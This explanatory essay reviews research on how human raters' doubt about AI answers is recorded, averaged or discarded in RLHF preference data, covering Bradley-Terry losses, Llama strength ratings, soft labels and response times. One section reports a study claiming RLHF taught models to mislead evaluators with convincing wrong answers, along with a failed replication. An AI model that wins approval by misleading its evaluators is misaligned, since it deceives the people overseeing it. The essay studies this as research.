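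The incomplete advice, which was assigned at random, raised people's confidence in the AI. Its effect on their confidence in themselves is less clear. Colombatto and colleagues write that advice boosted it, but the two groups' average self-confidence afterwards was the same after adjusting for their earlier ratings. The groups differed instead in how closely people's later ratings followed their earlier ones. The advice seems to have slightly raised self-confidence among people who started out unsure and slightly lowered it among those who started out sure. Among people who received advice, those whose plans stuck most closely to the AI's text ended up more confident in both the AI and themselves.

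Unlike the odd citation in the blood-pressure case, a missing step leaves nothing on the page that looks wrong. Readers have to think of the step themselves, and most of those who left it out probably had no doubt about it. A few may have noticed the gap and not bothered to fill it. Both ratings concern planning the whole event, so we can't use them to distinguish these groups or to detect a brief doubt someone had while reading the advice.

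### An older study of paid evaluators

The people in these experiments were answering questions or making plans with an AI's help. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) instead hired evaluators to judge AI answers. The models were small and are now long out of date, so the study is useful mainly for what it shows about how the evaluators behaved.

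Thirty-five people experienced in careful reading had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, along with its argument for that answer. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. The evaluators saw outputs from before and after the training without knowing which was which. The share of wrong answers they approved on the reading task rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. The share of wrong programs they approved rose from 30% to 48%. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540), so they had not become careless.

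Evaluators rated their confidence that the output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The researchers counted any rating above 50% as approval, so a hesitant 75% was treated the same as a certain 100%.

The pay for judging programs also discouraged doubt. A verdict given with full confidence earned $9 if correct and $1 if wrong, a verdict given with 75% confidence earned $4 if correct and $2 if wrong, and "unsure" earned $2. Even an evaluator with no idea whether a program worked did best by claiming certainty, which would pay $5 on average, compared with $3 for claiming 75% confidence and $2 for answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues deliberately discouraged "unsure" and warn readers not to treat the confidence ratings as true probabilities.

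Despite this, evaluators gave most of the extra wrong approvals of programs with 75% confidence. If those evaluators understood the pay, they passed up money to record that they weren't certain, yet still approved a faulty program. This is the closest these experiments come to showing evaluators doubt an output and approve it. But their doubt may not have been about the actual fault. Wen and colleagues suspect that the evaluators knew such problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs. On the reading task, by contrast, the training led evaluators to approve more wrong answers with full confidence.

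#### A failed replication

Wen and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback can teach a model to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with that study's training. For the reading task, the code cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the passage at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but couldn't check it against the text. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign of the model gaining reward while becoming less accurate.

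They repeated only one of the three training set-ups and didn't repeat the part with human evaluators. No later study seems to have done so either. Their criticism greatly weakens the claim about ordinary training. It weakens the finding about evaluators less, because evaluators did read these outputs and approved more of the wrong ones when the arguments were more convincing.

### Did people feel the doubt?

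People in these experiments gave answers with little sign of doubt. They might have felt doubt and gone with the AI anyway, or the AI's answer might have kept them from feeling any. Marcoccia and colleagues say their data can't show which happened. They suggest that people may have trusted the AI, that having an answer ready may have made committing to one seem easier, or that the AI's fluency may have blocked the feeling that would normally make them pause.

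A person can doubt their own knowledge ("I don't remember what colour the uniform was") or the AI's answer ("that doesn't look right"). The film studies are good evidence about people's doubt in their own knowledge. People who couldn't consult the AI were about 30% confident, and because the researchers assigned people at random, those who could consult it would presumably have been about as confident without it. Their average was 76%, so the AI's answer seems to have replaced their awareness of not knowing. It is unknown whether any of them also doubted the answer, as an evaluator who senses an error does.

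If people reported their confidence honestly, the 76% average makes it unlikely that most of them copied the AI's answer while strongly suspecting it was wrong. But they may have felt a doubt and then explained it away.

Brain recordings might catch a doubt that people don't report. *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) describes an experiment that used EEG to measure the brain's electrical activity through the scalp while people judged AI-generated content containing made-up details. The paper reports that the recordings could predict which words and sentences contained such details, but reliably only when the participant had recognised them.

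This fits the idea that people who miss an AI's error mostly feel no doubt about it, but the evidence is weak because the method could easily miss a faint doubt. It also contrasts with the older brain-scanning study in which a region associated with conflict was more active even when people answered wrongly. The tasks may explain the difference. A problem like Paul's includes the numbers that contradict its tempting clue, while a reader who meets an invented detail may know nothing that contradicts it.

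A more direct test would ask people for their own answer and their confidence in it, then show them the AI's answer. They would rate how likely the AI's answer is to be right as soon as they saw it, and again when they gave a final verdict. If no doubt arose, confidence in the AI's answer would be high both times. If people explained a doubt away, it would start low and rise. If they knowingly approved an error, it would still be low at the end. The experiment would also need a group that gave no ratings, since asking for confidence may change how people answer.

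### When it makes sense to defer

Deferring to a system that is usually right can be a good policy, and Shaw and Nave say that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational". In their results, even with an assistant that was wrong about half of the time, people averaged roughly 51% correct, slightly more than the 46% that people averaged alone.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain their results because their AI was nearly always wrong. But the participants had no obvious way of knowing that. Whether it was reasonable to rely on the AI depends on what they had reason to expect, and several current models get most of these questions right. Under the payment rules, anyone who expected the AI to be right more than half the time was correct to answer instead of saying "I don't know". The experiment shows that people didn't detect an unreliable AI, but they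 may still have had good reason to try it.

The defence is weaker for the puzzles, because anybody can expose the error with a ten-second check. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the two together cost $1.20, which is too much. A system's general reputation may also be a poor guide to how well it answers a particular kind of question. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) distinguishes appropriate delegation from deference beyond a system's demonstrated abilities, and warns that people may take a model's written-out reasoning as a sign of genuine deliberation.

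The case for deferring also changes when a person's job is to evaluate the AI. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers and 950 are right. A reviewer who approves everything is correct 95% of the time but catches none of the 50 errors. A second reviewer ignores the AI's reputation and judges each answer on its merits, with 90% accuracy on good and bad answers alike. This reviewer catches 45 errors but also rejects 95 good answers, so is correct less often overall. The second reviewer is still the better choice if approving a bad answer does more than about 2.1 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. An employer who scores reviewers by their share of correct verdicts would prefer the first, even though that reviewer's approvals give no information about which answers are wrong.

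A reviewer can defer to the AI without feeling certain. The first reviewer in this example has good reason to be 95% confident in each approval, and would be wrong to report 100%.

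## How much of a rater's doubt do preference datasets keep?

The rater in the blood-pressure case might have been 70% sure that answer A was better. That figure can affect training only if the rating screen collects it, the dataset stores it and the training method uses it. Developers have described these steps for several well-known models, and for most of those models, the rater's doubt is lost at one or more steps.

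### How a choice becomes a score

The usual way of training a reward model relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If *d* is answer A's score minus answer B's score, the chance that a rater prefers A is:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

Here e is about 2.718. The formula gives the 50% and 73% mentioned earlier for gaps of 0 and 1, and 95% for a gap of 3.

For each label, the training penalty, or loss, is −log P, where P is the probability the formula gives to the recorded choice. If the label is "A is better", the loss is 0.69 at a gap of 0, 0.31 at a gap of 1 and 0.05 at a gap of 3. The rater's 70% corresponds to a gap of about 0.85, but the loss keeps falling as the gap grows beyond that, so training on this label alone would widen the gap without limit.

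Opposing labels limit the gap between the reward model's scores for two responses. If raters choose A in 70% of similar pairs and B in the other 30%, the gap settles at 0.85, which corresponds to a 70% chance that a rater prefers A. The model then reflects the raters' doubt even though nobody recorded it. So binary labels can preserve doubt, but only when it makes raters choose differently from one another or from one pair to the next.

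### Strength ratings at Anthropic and Meta

Some developers have asked raters how strongly they prefer the answer they chose. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a model and choose between two replies at each turn. The crowdworkers could also mark how strong their preference was. The researchers left out every comparison marked with the weakest preference. They treated the rest as binary choices and counted a mild preference as much as an overwhelming one. The public files show which conversation was chosen and which was rejected in each comparison, but not the strength of the preference.

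The researchers told crowdworkers to reward only honest answers but did not expect them to check many facts. They often preferred replies with broken web links, which they could have caught by clicking. The labels don't show whether the crowdworkers suspected the links.

Bai and colleagues also compared the formula's percentages with raters' choices, and the two matched very well for helpfulness. But a reward model that predicts choices accurately will also reproduce raters' mistakes, including any preference for dead links. On a separate set of test comparisons, the model made three confident mistakes, each time favouring a thorough-sounding but misleading answer over an admission of ignorance.

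Meta kept more of the strength information a year later. For *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) had raters mark their chosen answer as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". They then subtracted a margin from the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers before calculating the loss. In the larger of the two versions they tested, the margins for these ratings were 3, 2, 1 and 0, respectively. Training therefore pushed the scores further apart when the rater's preference was stronger.

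A margin of 0, though, leaves the ordinary loss unchanged, so a choice the rater marked "unsure" affected the scores as much as it would have in a system that ignored how strongly raters preferred an answer. The margins also made little difference overall, raising the helpfulness model's average accuracy (how often it gave the higher score to the answer the rater had chosen) from 62.5% to about 63%.

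Accuracy depended much more on how strong the preference was:

| Rater's view of the chosen answer | Helpfulness model on helpfulness comparisons | Safety model on safety comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so the models could barely predict the "unsure" choices. Those raters may have chosen almost at random, or they may have noticed something that the models failed to learn. The figures also measure agreement with the raters, not whether the raters were right. If most raters had firmly preferred a polished answer with a bad citation, a model that did the same would have scored well.

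The share of "unsure" ratings rose sharply as Meta collected its 14 batches of comparisons. Touvron and colleagues explain that the model had improved, so raters often had to choose between two equally good answers. Because the batches also grew, much of the data comes from when raters were least sure. The last four batches contain 55% of the 1.4 million comparisons.

For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta again used four levels but renamed the lowest "marginally better", so raters no longer had an option that mentioned being unsure. Meta trained only on comparisons rated at the top two levels and discarded the rest. It also dropped the margin, which had helped less as the dataset grew. Raters could now edit the answer they preferred or ask the model to revise it. They could remove a citation they knew was wrong, but would have had little to correct if they only suspected a problem.

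### Averaging several raters

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a dataset that records raters' preferences in unusual detail. Three to five people judged each pair of answers, rated their preference as slight, ordinary or strong, and explained it in writing. They could reject both answers as invalid but couldn't call them equally good, a rule meant to discourage "sitting-on-the-fence behavior" and make raters look closely at small differences.

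Combining the ratings removes some of the detail. The combined label for each pair is the average of its three most similar ratings, rounded to a whole number. Suppose three people rate answer A in the blood-pressure case as "better", which counts as −2. A fourth opens the source, finds that the trial never measured sleep and rates B as "much better", or +3. The three most similar ratings are all −2, so the combined label is "A is better", with no sign of disagreement. The rule protects the data from careless outliers, but here it would also discard the rating from the only person who checked the source.

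Wang and colleagues dropped 10% of the pairs because even the three most similar ratings were too far apart. They excluded another 22% because the average rounded to zero, as it does when two people slightly prefer one answer and a third slightly prefers the other. Agreement between raters rose from 0.489 to 0.878, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Some of that rise is automatic, because removing pairs on which raters disagreed raises agreement among the rest. When three people all slightly prefer the same answer, the pair stays in the dataset, labeled as a slight preference.

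### How far AI judges have replaced raters

Many newer systems use a generative reward model, a language model that reads the answers and writes out an assessment before scoring them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes one that Nvidia trained on human comparisons, votes from a public chatbot arena and synthetic safety examples. The model learned to predict which answer people preferred and how helpful each answer was. The report cites research in which such models performed better on new material than traditional Bradley-Terry models.

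During training, the AI judge then makes far more comparisons than people could. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the judge compares every pair of the model's answers to the same prompt. The judge in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares each answer with a fixed one from another model and averages its scores on several criteria. That system's training data still include newly collected preferences. People in these systems mostly supply examples for the judge to learn from, so the judge doesn't learn whatever their labels leave out.

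Other developers don't need a person to choose between the answers. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), researchers paired answers from a larger and a smaller model and labelled the larger model's answer as better. Training on these labels worked about as well as training on an AI judge's labels on most tests, with one benchmark noted as an exception. *Olmo 3* (2025) extends the idea by pairing answers with worse ones to create a clear difference in quality. For a story-writing system, *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) has several AI models vote on each pair and keeps only pairs with high agreement.

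A Manning book on these methods describes synthetic data as "increasingly replacing human annotation", but the replacement is incomplete. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that human preferences remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation. The published examples also come largely from developers of open models, and other companies may work differently.

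Some recent datasets include raters' reasons for their choices, which could preserve a specific doubt such as "I couldn't confirm the trial". *EnGRICH* (2026) describes a training set of 60,000 pairs, of which 12,000 have critiques derived from human comments and 48,000 have only the choice. Raters for *PrivacyAlign* (2026) explained their judgments about AI agents that might leak private information. One of its two methods gives those explanations, including any doubts the raters wrote down, to an AI judge. The other trains a reward model only on the preferences and on yes-or-no labels for leaks, so the written doubts would not reach it.

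AI judges don't call ties on the same pairs as people. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a small comparison of a trained model with the version before training. The majority verdict of four AI judges was a tie on 23% of the pairs. The human majority picked a winner on only 59%, leaving about 41% without one. The human raters weren't experts, so some may have called a tie because they couldn't tell which answer was right.

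### Equal, doubtful or disputed

A weak preference can mean several things. Two lentil soup recipes may be equally good, and a cook who has made both can be certain of that. In the blood-pressure case, one answer is clearly better, but the rater can't tell which without opening the source. Or one reader may want a short answer and another a long one, and neither doubts their own preference.

A developer would want to respond differently to each pair. The two recipes should get nearly equal scores, while the blood-pressure pair needs somebody to check the trial. For the short and long answers, it would help to know what the user wanted. But any of the three can produce a tie, a "slightly better" rating or an even split between raters.

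Datasets and training methods often merge a rater's doubt with indifference or with disagreement between raters. Llama 2's raters used the same option, the lowest, for a negligible difference and for being unsure. Wang and colleagues excluded 22% of pairs, on which raters had disagreed, and called them "low-confidence preferences", though each rater may have been confident. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, interpret a tie vote as "uncertainty or indifference", which are different reasons for not choosing.

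In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied why raters disagree. They used two datasets in which raters had conflicting preferences on 39% and 24% of pairs, excluding pairs where no one had more than a slight preference. In the sample they examined by hand from each dataset, differences in length played a part in 38% and 44% of disagreements, and errors in 14% and 24%. In one pair, the responses took 356 and 53 words to answer whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. Neither length is wrong, and more careful checking wouldn't settle which is better.

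The researchers examined disagreements between raters, so their figures for errors probably understate how often errors matter. If every rater misses a false citation, or suspects it and approves the answer anyway, the raters don't disagree and the error isn't counted.

Zhang and colleagues also found that standard reward models favoured one answer about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed. Even when most raters had called a pair a tie, a model trained on majority votes gave its preferred answer an average 66% chance of winning, compared with 79% when raters agreed on a winner. The lowest possible figure is 50%, because the researchers always measured the chance for the answer the model preferred.

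### Do people repeat their weak preferences?

If a weak preference reflects doubt, the same person might choose differently on another day. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) offers a small test. Its 87 participants compared answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

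Raters chose the same answer again in 34 of the 46 comparisons where they had first rated it "much better" (73.9%) and in 17 of the 29 where they had rated it "slightly better" (58.6%). The researchers then built and tested their reward model on only the "much better" comparisons, which were 291 of the 821 judgments.

The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few cases it could be due to chance (p is about .17 by a simple calculation). Some people who didn't repeat a choice may also have switched to "about the same", a smaller change than choosing the other answer. People were asked which answer they would rather receive, so the results are better evidence of how stable tastes are than of doubts over facts.

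People also failed to repeat about a quarter of their strong preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues found similar instability in ratings of chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. When the same person rated nearly identical exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 cases. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The most widely used preference datasets seldom include repeated items, so researchers usually can't check them for this instability.

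### A hundred raters who are 55% sure

Inconsistent choices can help a reward model learn how unsure people are, even though each label records only a choice. Suppose a hundred raters compare a fluent answer with a clumsy one, and each is 55% sure that the fluent one is better. If they choose in proportion to their confidence, about 55 will pick the fluent answer and 45 the clumsy one. The Bradley-Terry formula fits those labels best when the fluent answer's reward is 0.20 higher, which gives it a 55% chance of being chosen and so matches the raters' confidence.

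Suppose a hundred raters each think a fluent answer has a 55% chance of being better than a clumsy one. If each picks the answer that seems more likely to be better, which is a sensible way to choose, all hundred pick the fluent one. The labels are the same as if every rater had been certain, and adding a thousand raters who choose the same way would only make the result look firmer. If the raters' confidence is accurate, the clumsy answer is better in 45 of every 100 pairs like this, but the reward model learns that fluent answers always win.

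Real raters will fall somewhere in between, because their confidence varies. If their confidence that the fluent answer is better follows a bell curve centered on 55%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each rater picks the likelier answer, about 69% will choose the fluent one. The labels would then contain some doubt, but much less than the raters felt.

Even when raters' choices vary with their doubt, a dataset with only a few raters per pair may not preserve it. If five raters are each 55% confident in one response and choose it 55% of the time, they will split 3 to 2 about 61% of the time. Huang and colleagues point out that existing methods commonly give a 3-to-2 vote the same label as a 5-to-0 vote. A reward model can still learn about the doubt from many similar pairs whose majorities differ, but the label on this pair no longer shows that the raters disagreed.

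The problem is worst when something sways most raters in the same direction. People who fell for the Moses question mostly gave the same tempting answer, even though they weren't certain of it. If fluent AI text is similarly tempting, many raters could favour it despite a faint doubt.

The order of the answers may have a similar but smaller effect. In the data from Wang and colleagues, the combined label slightly favoured the second answer in 18.5% of pairs and the first in 14.8%. For stronger preferences, the figures were nearly equal, at 23.1% and 21.7%. When the choice was close, raters may have picked the answer they read last, though stronger models may also have written more of the second answers. Developers can cancel an effect of order by shuffling the answers, but this doesn't cancel a preference for fluent text, because an answer is equally fluent in either position.

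Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that averaging fails when less consistent raters give systematically higher or lower scores than others. In a dataset of harm ratings on a 100-point scale, the less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Part of this gap may come from the scale's upper limit, since a person who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

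### Why discard weak preferences?

Discarding weak preferences solves some of these problems. If the hundred raters who are 55% sure all mark the fluent answer "slightly better", Llama 3's rule removes the pair before the reward model can learn false certainty from it, which is better than keeping the pair as an ordinary binary label. Llama 2's reward models predicted "unsure" choices only about 55% of the time, so dropping them may lose little that the model could have learned.

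Clear differences may also be more useful for training. Touvron and colleagues write that accuracy on clearly different answers matters most for improving the final model. *CuratorKIT* (2026) describes software that applies a similar idea to data scored by an AI judge. It drops a pair if the rejected answer is also good, because the contrast is too weak to teach much. The delta-learning results support this approach, since pairs with a clear difference gave good results even when both answers came from weak models.

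The argument for discarding weak preferences is strongest when the two answers really are about equally good. When a fact is doubtful, a rater's weak preference may be the only sign that someone should check it, and discarding the pair removes that sign along with the unreliable label. The filter also depends on raters marking their doubt. A rater who has explained away an odd citation, or who is hurrying to meet a quota, may click "better", and the pair then stays in the dataset.

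Discarding pairs that raters were unsure about also changes which questions the reward model learns from. A pair that depends on a hard medical detail is more likely to be discarded than one with an obvious spelling mistake. As models improve and their remaining errors become harder to spot, raters will probably be unsure about more of the pairs that contain an error.

Developers can leave a pair out of training and still keep its ratings. The creators of both datasets originally published only the combined labels, but they had kept the individual judgments, so Zhang and colleagues could study why raters disagreed.

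## Does recorded doubt improve what a model learns from ratings?

Suppose the rating screen in the blood-pressure case had asked how sure the rater was, and the dataset had kept the answer, 70%. A developer could then train on a soft label, which stores the choice as a probability. If *p* is the recorded probability that A is better, the loss for the pair is:

loss = −*p* × log P(A preferred) − (1 − *p*) × log P(B preferred)

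An ordinary label sets *p* to 1, so training keeps pushing the two scores further apart. With *p* at 0.7, the loss is lowest when A's score is 0.85 above B's. The reward model still learns to prefer A, the worse answer, but mildly instead of strongly.

### Soft labels

Developers can get the probability in several ways. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses the share of raters who preferred A, so seven votes out of ten become 0.7. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) lets graded answers take values between 0 and 1. Asking each rater for a percentage is the most direct method, but *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) cites research showing that people are poor at putting numbers on their uncertainty.

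The researchers gave their own raters an "unsure" option instead. They showed 480 people about 70 images of digits each, and each person answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9. An "unsure" counted half as much as a "yes", so someone who said "yes" to 4 and "unsure" to 9 contributed 67% to 4 and 33% to 9. The researchers averaged these percentages over about six people to get each image's soft label.

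New ratings can help a model both by recording doubt and by correcting wrong labels. The new majority disagreed with the original label on about 3% of the ordinary images and about 33% of a deliberately ambiguous set. To separate the two effects, Pavlovic and her co-authors also trained models on the new majority labels without the doubt. On ordinary images that had divided the raters, three small neural networks got 58.9%, 60.2% and 73.7% right when trained on soft labels, which keep the doubt, and 58.0%, 56.4% and 69.8% when trained on majority labels. The researchers see a larger benefit beyond accuracy. On difficult images, models trained on soft labels gave probabilities closer to the spread of the raters' answers, and their results varied less from one training run to the next.

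Another version of the labels counted "unsure" as a full "yes" and did about as well, at 57.1%, 61.0% and 74.7%. The networks seem to have gained from learning which digits people thought possible, but little from the strength of each person's doubt.

A soft label of 0.7 doesn't show whether the rater could have resolved the doubt by checking. People looking at a blurry digit already have all the evidence, but the rater with the odd citation could have opened the source.

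Collecting several ratings per item also leaves fewer ratings for new items. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trained an AI judge on soft labels from 5,000 prompts with ten ratings each. The judge did better than the same judge without training, but worse than judges trained on a larger set of single-choice labels. The paper attributes the shortfall to the variety of the larger set.

### Grades and ties

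Many rating screens ask for a grade, such as "slightly better", and developers must decide how to use it. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares three existing methods with a new one. One existing method is Llama 2's margins. Another multiplies the loss by 1, 2 or 3, so that a strong preference counts three times as much as a slight one. The third turns grades into soft labels, for example 0.95 for the strongest and 0.65 for the weakest. Developers choose the numbers by hand in all three.

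The new method estimates them from the data. It divides the range of possible score gaps into zones, one for each grade, and training searches for the scores and zone boundaries that make the recorded grades most probable. A tie has a zone of its own in the middle. If that zone runs from −0.5 to 0.5 and the score gap is *d*, then:

P(tie) = F(0.5 − *d*) − F(−0.5 − *d*), where F(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

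This gives a 24% chance of a tie when the scores are equal and 11% when they differ by 2, so a recorded tie pulls the two scores closer together.

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models on each of two graded datasets and scored them on two benchmarks. The main version of the new method had the best average in seven of the twelve comparisons. On RewardBench, one of the benchmarks, it averaged 78.5% across the six set-ups, compared with 76.8% for multiplying the loss, 75.4% for margins and 73.8% for soft labels. Soft labels may have done worst because the probabilities were guesses. In the example, "slightly better" becomes 0.75, a figure that isn't based on how often raters who click it are right or agree with one another.

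Those comparisons don't include a reward model that ignores grades. In a separate test with one model and one dataset, the ordinary model made 433 errors on RewardBench and the new method made 282. When the new method was wrong, its score gap was 87% smaller on average, which the researchers interpret as fewer confident errors. But the method penalizes large zone boundaries, which probably keeps all of its scores small, so the two models' raw gaps aren't directly comparable.

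There is less evidence about ties among human raters. *SoliReward* (2025), which is about AI-generated video, argues that forcing people to choose between similar outputs adds noise and discards their uncertainty. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports gains from including ties in training, but it had no human ratings with ties. In the blood-pressure case, a tie would have done less damage than "A is better", but it would also have hidden the need to look at the trial.

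### Response time

A rater who hesitates also takes longer, and a rating website can log the response time without asking an extra question. Researchers who use response times mostly rely on the drift-diffusion model, a standard account in psychology of how people choose between two options.

In this model, a person keeps a running tally of evidence that starts at zero. Evidence for A moves it up, evidence for B moves it down, and random noise jolts it in both directions. The person chooses A when the tally reaches +*a* and B when it reaches −*a*. The average movement per unit of time is the drift, *v*, which stands for how much better one answer seems to that person. The boundary, *a*, stands for how much evidence the person wants before choosing. Weak preferences take longer because the tally wanders for a while before it reaches either boundary. With one unit of noise, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar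 and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give these formulas:

P(favoured answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2*av*))

mean time = (*a* / *v*) × tanh(*av*)

Here tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as *av* grows. For a boundary of 1, the formulas give:

| Drift (*v*) | Chance of choosing the favoured answer | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.99 |
| 1.5 | 95% | 0.60 |
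| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

Without the response times, this is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with a score gap of 2*av*. The times add most when a preference is strong. Almost everyone picks the favoured answer whether the drift is 1.5 or 3, so a developer would need many choices to tell the two apart, but the mean time at 3 is nearly half that at 1.5. The times add little when a preference is weak, because a person with no preference takes 1.00 on average, hardly longer than someone with a drift of 0.2.

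Individual times also vary widely. In the same model, the standard deviation is about 0.80 at a drift of 0.2 and 0.43 at a drift of 1.5, so the two sets of times overlap heavily, and one slow click is weak evidence that a rater was in doubt.

#### Theorems and simulated people

Sawarni and colleagues start from the formulas, which imply that the drift equals the average choice divided by the average time when choices count as +1 or −1 and the boundary is 1. At a drift of 1.5, the average choice is 0.905 and the average time is 0.603. Raters usually see a pair only once, so the developer has to estimate its average time from other pairs, and a poor estimate would distort the reward. The researchers therefore design a loss for which small errors in that estimate have only a second-order effect.

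The researchers prove that, when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the error from using choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the true weights. The error grows much more slowly when they also use response times. Their experiments agree with the theorem, including one on a public collection of AI-generated images. But they used the drift-diffusion model to simulate the choices and response times in every experiment. For the images, they treated an existing model's scores as the true preferences. The experiments show that the method would work for people who behave exactly as the drift-diffusion model assumes.

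#### A test with human times

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) assumes much less. It compares response times only within one rater and among texts of similar length, and uses only their order. Suppose a rater took 10 seconds over one pair of answers and 40 seconds over another. If the reward model scores the chosen answer 2.0 higher than the rejected one in the fast pair and 0.5 higher in the slow pair, the combined loss is 0.78. Swapping the gaps raises it to 1.93. Training therefore widens the gap for the fast choice relative to the slow one, while still pushing the model to favour the rater's chosen answer in both pairs.

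On simulated choices and response times, this method matched an ordinary reward model while using 61% to 83% as much data. Kaufmann and his co-authors then tried it on MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs of AI answers. Four people rated each pair, and the dataset records how long they took and whether they called their preference slight or clear. For training, the researchers drew one of the four ratings at random, because most developers would have only one rating per pair. They scored the reward models on the RewardBench 2 benchmark and averaged the results over 30 training runs.

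| What the method used to order the choices | Score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary reward model) | 52.6% |
| Random order | 47.7% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| The rater's own "slight" or "clear" | 53.2% |
| Agreement among the four raters | 55.6% |

Human response times were no more useful than a random order, and both made the model worse than ignoring strength did. The gain from stated strength could easily be due to chance (p = .41).

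Using agreement among raters in training improved the model by 3 points. The model matched the ordinary one with about 30% fewer pairs, but each pair needed four ratings, so it took about 2.8 times as many ratings in total. The gain also depended on how the loss used the agreement scores. When Kaufmann and his co-authors used the same scores as soft labels, the gain was only half a point, which could have been due to chance.

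The MultiPref times are a poor test of hesitation because they include the time raters spent grading several qualities and justifying their choices. A rater's time correlated at 0.47 with the length of the text, but only at −0.05 to −0.08 with agreement among the four raters. Times from a simple choice between two short answers might be more informative.

#### Raters who want different things

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use response times for a different problem, estimating the average preference of raters who disagree. Suppose 70% of raters mildly prefer answer A, with a drift of 0.5, and 30% strongly prefer answer B, with a drift of 1.5. With a boundary of 1, about 53% of the votes go to A, but the average drift is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 1.5 = −0.10, which favours B. Anonymous votes aren't enough to detect this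 without response times, which help because the people who care most choose fastest. The researchers prove that an estimate that gives faster choices more weight approaches the true average as the data grow, even if each person makes only one choice.

Their human data come from 98 people who made 13,793 choices between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. The researchers estimated each person's preferences from their choices, then tried to recover the group's average from anonymous samples. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match in direction, the estimate with response times reached 0.998, while the one without them levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. Adding the times reduced the error from about 6.5 degrees to 3.6. These choices reflect tastes, though, so preferring money sooner is not a mistake.

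Echenique and his co-authors write that the standard datasets for aligning language models don't yet include response times. MultiPref is an exception, though its recorded times cover much more than the time spent choosing.

### What a slow choice can mean

A rater may pause because the answer is long, the phone is ringing or they are working carefully. In the drift-diffusion model, careful people have a higher boundary, meaning they need more evidence before they choose. Someone with a boundary of 2 and a strong preference (a drift of 1.5) takes 1.33 units of time on average, longer than a hasty person with a boundary of 1 and hardly any preference. Echenique and colleagues assume that all raters share one boundary, but acknowledge that caution may vary between raters and over time.

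Kaufmann and colleagues compare each rater only with themselves, which removes differences between careful and hasty people but not differences between pairs. If the rater in the blood-pressure case had spent four minutes reading the trial and then chosen B, that would have been the best-informed label of the hour. Ranking labels by response time would still have placed it among the rater's weakest preferences.

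Even in the model, choice and response time are independent for a given drift and boundary, so a slow choice is no more likely to be wrong than a fast one. At a drift of 1.5, the 5% of choices that go against the rater's own leaning take as long on average as the other 95%. Response time can help show how close a pair seemed to a rater, but it can't identify which choices were mistakes.

### Are the doubtful labels the wrong ones?

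Stated confidence avoids some of these problems, but people use confidence scales differently. Training on a soft label of 95% pushes the reward model toward a score gap of 2.94, while a label of 65% pushes it toward 0.62. If one rater usually reports 95% and another 65%, the first rater's taste will shape the reward model far more, whether or not that rater is right more often. Developers could correct for this by comparing each rating with the same rater's usual confidence.

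Recorded doubt would still be useful only if raters were less sure when they are wrong than when they are right, and preference datasets offer few ways to check this. *CMI-RewardBench* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset that could help. Its 31 annotators judged 4,027 pairs of AI-generated music clips and gave each vote a confidence score from 1 to 5. Three annotators later judged the 500 test pairs again and agreed with the original labels about 75% of the time. If the votes they reversed were mostly low-confidence ones, confidence would be a useful guide to label quality, at least for taste in music.

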